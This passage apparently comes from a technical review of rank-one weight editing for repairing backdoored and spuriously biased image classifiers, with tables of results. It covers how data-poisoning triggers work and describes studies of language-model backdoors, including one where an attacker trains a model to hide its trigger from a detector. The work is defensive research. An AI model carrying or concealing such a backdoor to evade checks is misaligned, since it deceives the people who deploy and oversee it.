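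These results don't show how Class Vectors compare with rank-one rewriting. DirMatch matches features, as rank-one rewriting does, but it doesn't use C or restrict the edit to rank one. In the snow and label tests, the Class Vector weight edit also trains about 4.7 million weights, roughly the whole feed-forward part of the last block. Its small advantage over DirMatch may come from averaging the shift over several pictures, which removes details specific to any one picture.

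## Removing backdoors and spurious cues with one cleaned image (2026)

A backdoor is a fault that a network learns from its training data, whereas snow confuses a classifier because its training data contained little snow. An attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and relabels them as a single target category. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns almost any image with the trigger to the target category. Spurious cues can arise without an attacker, for instance when a mark happens to appear mostly on images of one category.

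*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, which Peiyu Yang and colleagues presented at CVPR 2026, uses rewriting to repair both faults. The exemplar pairs a corrupted image x′, which contains the trigger or mark, with a cleaned copy x. The key is the chosen layer's input features for x′, and the value is the layer's output for x. The edited layer should then respond to x′ as if the trigger or mark were absent.

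The network already gives the right response to the clean image, so the edit only has to redirect the corrupted features to that response. This was also true in 2021, when an ordinary wheel supplied the value for a wooden one and a blank patch supplied the value for the word "iPod". The researchers present it as a difference from earlier uses of rewriting, but the new element is that the network trained on the corrupted pattern.

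### The argument that learned faults are easier to repair

The paper argues that adapting a classifier to new conditions raises two problems. First, a key from an unfamiliar kind of image may lie outside the span of the stored keys, meaning that no weighted sum of them can produce it. C does not record the part outside the span, the residual r, which according to the paper makes the edit disturb old associations. Second, a few images from an unfamiliar source may give a poor estimate of the new key. A backdoored network has trained on corrupted images, so their keys are already among the stored ones, and the paper argues that this avoids both problems.

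The argument about C is weak. If a key lies outside the span of the stored keys, C has no ordinary inverse, and C⁻¹k* is undefined. The proof in the appendix therefore uses (C + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. This maps the residual r to r/λ. But r is orthogonal to every stored key, so this part of the direction does not change the layer's output for any of them. Null-space projection is designed to find such directions.

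The two-dimensional example shows how an edit can greatly change the output for a key missing from the sample used to compute C. Suppose the sample contained the ordinary key (3, 0) but not (0, 1). C then has the rows (9, 0) and (0, 0). With λ = 0.1, the edit direction for k* = (1, 1) is about (0.11, 10). An edit that returns (1, 3) for k* changes the output for (3, 0) from (3, 0) to (3, 0.07), compared with (3, 0.6) when C included both keys. The output for the missing key (0, 1) changes from (0, 1) to (0, 2.98).

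Adding k* to the stored keys, as proposed in the paper, does not prevent this. C then has the rows (10, 1) and (1, 1), the direction becomes (0, 1), and the output for the missing key changes to (0, 3). Only a sample that includes (0, 1) would protect that output. When C already has an inverse, adding k* only rescales C⁻¹k*, by the same algebra that relates MEMIT to rewriting. In a linear layer, Λ compensates for the rescaling, so the edit stays the same.

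Few keys are likely to fall outside the span. In ResNet-18, the main network in these tests, the keys of the last convolution have 512 entries. Each ImageNet picture supplies 49 keys, one for each location on a 7 × 7 grid, so as few as eleven pictures could span the whole space.

The argument about sample size also depends on the doubtful assumption that the training objective includes a term pulling the network's features towards k*. A classifier trained on labels has no such term. One image might be enough for a simpler reason. Training rewarded the network for detecting the trigger on many different pictures, so it has probably developed a fairly consistent feature for it. A direction found in one corrupted image should then match the others, which gives their keys a share of the edit close to one. This reasoning doesn't extend to snowy roads, because nothing in ordinary training encourages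 a network to represent them all alike.

### Searching for the layer

Santurkar and colleagues edited the last convolutional layer in their practical tests. Peiyu Yang and colleagues edited each layer of a ResNet-18 separately and found that the best one depended on the fault and the dataset. They therefore developed a search that compares the corrupted image with its clean copy:

1. For every layer, the program calculates integrated gradients. It blends x′ gradually into x and measures how strongly the prediction depends on each feature along the way. It then multiplies the accumulated gradient by the difference between the feature's values in the two images. The result, the feature's attribution, estimates how much that feature contributes to the change in the prediction.
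2. It combines the layer's attributions M with the edit direction by forming M(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The layer's score is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
3. It applies a rewriting edit to the layer with the highest score, for a fixed number of steps.
4. It measures the network's accuracy on ordinary images and the remaining difference between its predictions for x and x′. If the total loss of accuracy is within a preset budget, it keeps the edit and starts again at step 1. It stops when the predictions are close enough or an edit exceeds the budget.

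For backdoors, the budget was 3% of accuracy and the target difference was 0.1%. Each step is a rank-one edit, but a full repair can change several layers.

Integrated gradients make layers comparable because the attributions in each layer should add up to the total change in the prediction. If the probability of the correct category rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the attributions should sum to 0.9 in every layer. This holds only approximately here, because features do not change in a straight line as one image blends into another, and the researchers used only two blending steps.

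The score is a rough heuristic. If M is a single vector, the size of M(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is the length of M times the length of C⁻¹k*. The score therefore does not depend on the angle between the two vectors, although the paper describes this step as a projection onto the edit direction. The score does depend on the scale of the features, because halving all the keys in a layer doubles the length of C⁻¹k*.

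Even so, the search worked well when checked against the results of editing every layer in turn. It found the best layer in four of five ResNet-18 networks (8 candidate layers each), four of five ResNet-34s (16 each) and one of two EfficientNet-B4s (12 each). The best layer was always among its top five choices. By contrast, causal tracing had been almost useless for choosing a layer for individual facts in GPT-J. However, the test covered only twelve networks, and with so few candidate layers a user could try them all.

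### Results on backdoors

The main test used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and on ImageNet. The trigger was a Firefox logo blended into the image at half strength. The researchers added it to 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and 0.1% in ImageNet. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's category.

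| Method | Cleaned images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Attack success | ImageNet accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Pruning | 20 | 89.70% | 12.19% | 65.59% | 13.81% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.53% | 6.32% | 67.17% | 8.73% |
| Rewriting, last layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
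| Rewriting, layer search | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
| Rewriting, layer search | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

Pruning removes neurons linked to the trigger, while A-ClArC adds a module that models the unwanted feature, then retrains the network. Rewriting with one cleaned image worked better than either method did with twenty. Most of the improvement came from rewriting itself, since editing the last layer already reduced attack success to about 3%.

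On CIFAR-10 the layer search was better on both measures, but on ImageNet it was not. With one cleaned image, it lowered attack success by 1.4 points more than the last-layer edit did, but it also lowered accuracy by 2.28 points, compared with 1.18. The 2.28-point loss is equal to about 1,140 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, and is about nine times the limit that Santurkar and colleagues set for their edits. Using twenty cleaned images reduced the loss to 0.21 points.

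The layer search helped more with a second logo. On ImageNet, the last-layer edit reduced attack success from 78.24% to 15.24%, and the layer search reduced it to 6.15%. The 1 to 3% attack success reported for the first logo may therefore be lower than a user should expect from a single image.

The researchers also tested whether a repair carries over to different versions of the trigger. In one test, the exemplar had a logo at half strength, according to *Dynamic Model Editing for Efficient Correction*, an earlier draft by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues. The edit reduced attack success from at least 95% at every strength tested to 5.2% at half strength and 6.8 to 7.9% for fainter and stronger logos. An edit made with the logo in the bottom-right corner left attack success at 6.4% there and 9.0 to 9.5% in three other positions. The networks had trained on logos at all of these strengths and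 positions, so the tests measure only whether a repair carries over between versions of a trigger that the network already treated alike.

### Marks that accompany the right label

For spurious cues, the researchers added a logo to 50 or 60% of the training images in one category and kept the correct labels. The networks then recognised that category more accurately when the logo was present. The researchers measured the difference in accuracy between images with and without the logo, which should be close to zero if the network ignores the logo.

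They also used photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC collection, in which some benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them. No clean copies existed, so the researchers covered the patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the picture. They edited an EfficientNet-B4 network using ten cleaned photographs instead of one.

| Method | CIFAR-10, unmarked | CIFAR-10, marked | ImageNet, unmarked | ImageNet, marked | Skin, unmarked | Skin, marked |
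|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 94.42% | 100.00% | 81.25% | 91.66% | 61.50% | 87.50% |
| Fine-tuning, 20 images | 88.97% | 99.62% | 64.58% | 74.99% | 53.00% | 64.50% |
| A-ClArC, 20 images | 76.77% | 79.34% | 75.66% | 82.25% | 54.50% | 59.50% |
| Rewriting, last layer | 96.65% | 98.88% | 81.25% | 87.50% | 60.00% | 64.50% |
| Rewriting, layer search | 94.29% | 96.15% | 81.66% | 85.83% | 61.00% | 62.50% |

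The layer search reduced the gap from 5.6 to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, from 10.4 to 4.2 on ImageNet, and from 26 to 1.5 on the skin lesions. Accuracy on unmarked images barely changed, which matters because a network that fails on every image also has no gap. P-ClArC, a method related to A-ClArC, had a gap of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but recognised only 17% of the images in the affected category.

The ImageNet result is based on very few images. The test set has 50 images per category, so each accounts for two percentage points, and the improvement amounts to about three images.

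On the skin lesions, the network could no longer use the patches as a cue and was no better at classifying lesions from the skin itself, so accuracy on photographs with patches fell from 87.5% to 62.5%. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 79% to 80%. The most dangerous mistake would be calling a malignant lesion benign because of a patch beside it, and the paper does not report how often this happened before or after the edit.

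Rewriting did much less for natural backgrounds than for added logos. On Waterbirds, rewriting with ten cleaned images raised a ResNet-34's accuracy on its worst group from 62.9 to 69.2%, with no change in overall accuracy. Fine-tuning reached 63.1% and Group DRO 63.6%, but Kirichenko and colleagues reported a far higher result for Group DRO with a ResNet-50. The networks differ in size, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the Group DRO baseline here was weak. Rewriting may have helped less with backgrounds because they vary from picture to picture, so a direction taken from ten images may miss much of what the network relies on.

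Changing a single entry of a weight matrix is the smallest possible rank-one edit. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) removes a network's reliance on a spurious feature by changing the one weight that contributes most to the network's behaviour on a fictitious class built for the purpose. The paper reports results comparable to or better than those of methods that retrain the network.

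### What the fine-tuned networks received

The appendix to *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* explains that fine-tuning retrained only the last convolutional layer. Fine-tuning had the same accuracy budget as rewriting but no layer search, so the fairest comparison is with the last-layer edit, which still performed much better. The experiments do not test fine-tuning the whole network or fine-tuning only an early block, which had worked best on corrupted images in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

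The training data may matter more than the choice of layer. The earlier draft describes the data for all the methods as cleaned samples from the original training set. If fine-tuning used only cleaned images, the trigger never appeared with a correct label, and nothing in the loss penalized the model's response to it. Rewriting always uses both images of the pair.

The method needs images for C and labelled images to check the accuracy budget after every step of the layer search, so it uses more data than the cleaned images alone.

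Later experiments on language models included the missing information in fine-tuning. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared weight edits with several kinds of fine-tuning, including one that used prompts containing the trigger, paired with normal answers. Across six backdoors in Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuning with the trigger reduced average attack success from 99.5% to 29.4%, while fine-tuning on clean prompts alone reduced it to 69.3%. Their method, NEEDLE, reduced it to 1.7%. Fine-tuning with the trigger almost eliminated backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse a request, but it left attack success above 80% for those that inserted a secret key into code.

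NEEDLE first finds the average difference between the model's hidden states with and without the trigger, then makes a rank-one change to each edited matrix so that it can't add anything in that direction. On its own, the change weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions involved in refusing. In one test, harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. Preserving four refusal directions and correcting the remaining drift reduced the increase to 5.8 points. Tests of ordinary accuracy could easily miss this side effect.

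### Backdoors in Vision Transformers

Peiyu Yang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied backdoors in ViT-B/16 using a different rank-one edit. They averaged the difference between the hidden states of images with and without the trigger, and scaled the result to a vector r̂ of length one. They then changed the embedding matrix and the output matrices of every attention and feed-forward part to

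W_new = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW).

The layer can then no longer add anything along r̂ for any input. Rewriting fixes the row vector of the update, which determines which inputs the edit affects. This projection instead fixes the column vector, which is the output direction to remove, and does not use C.

Across 33 networks, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The networks gave the original label to 64.7% of the images with triggers, up from 2.1%. The edit failed only on CIFAR-100, against an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image. The success rates of all the other attacks fell below 5%.

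One direction was enough to remove most backdoors, which supports the idea that a network represents a learned trigger fairly consistently. The results also show that an editor can remove backdoors without C, at least when changing every block. The experiment did not test whether a single exemplar or a single edited layer would be enough.

The choice of token also matters. For most attacks, information about the trigger appeared in the class token abruptly, over two or three layers partway through the network. A key taken from the class token in an earlier block would therefore not capture the trigger.

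### Finding the fault first

All of these repairs require someone to have already found an image or prompt with the fault, and rewriting also requires a clean copy. The earlier draft by Yang and colleagues lists both requirements as limitations, and Karayalçin and colleagues call prior knowledge of the trigger an unrealistic assumption for a defence. In the logo experiments, a clean copy was always available because the researchers had added the logo themselves. A user can paint over a visible patch, as the researchers did with the skin lesions, but some backdoors are triggered by a slight warping of the whole image, which is hard to see and leaves nothing obvious to paint over. The rewriting experiments did not include such triggers.

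Other methods try to find the trigger. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reconstructs a synthetic trigger for a suspect network without examples of the real one, then trains a low-rank adapter so that the network classifies images with the trigger correctly. The removal did not converge for one stealthy trigger that covered the full image.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared the weights of suspect small language models with those of clean models and ranked every token by how unusually the weight changes affected it. The top token was part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. In earlier tests on 17 models, a rank-one projection based on the top token reduced attack success from 100% to 14% on average, while an epoch of fine-tuning on clean data left it at 99%. But an attacker who trained the model to keep the ranking statistic low hid the trigger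 without weakening the backdoor.

Knowing the trigger can also make an edit unnecessary. On six of the backdoors, Khilar deleted the recovered token from each prompt, which reduced average attack success to 5%, compared with 10% for the edit. But this filter has to run wherever people use the model, whereas copies of the edited weights keep the edit.
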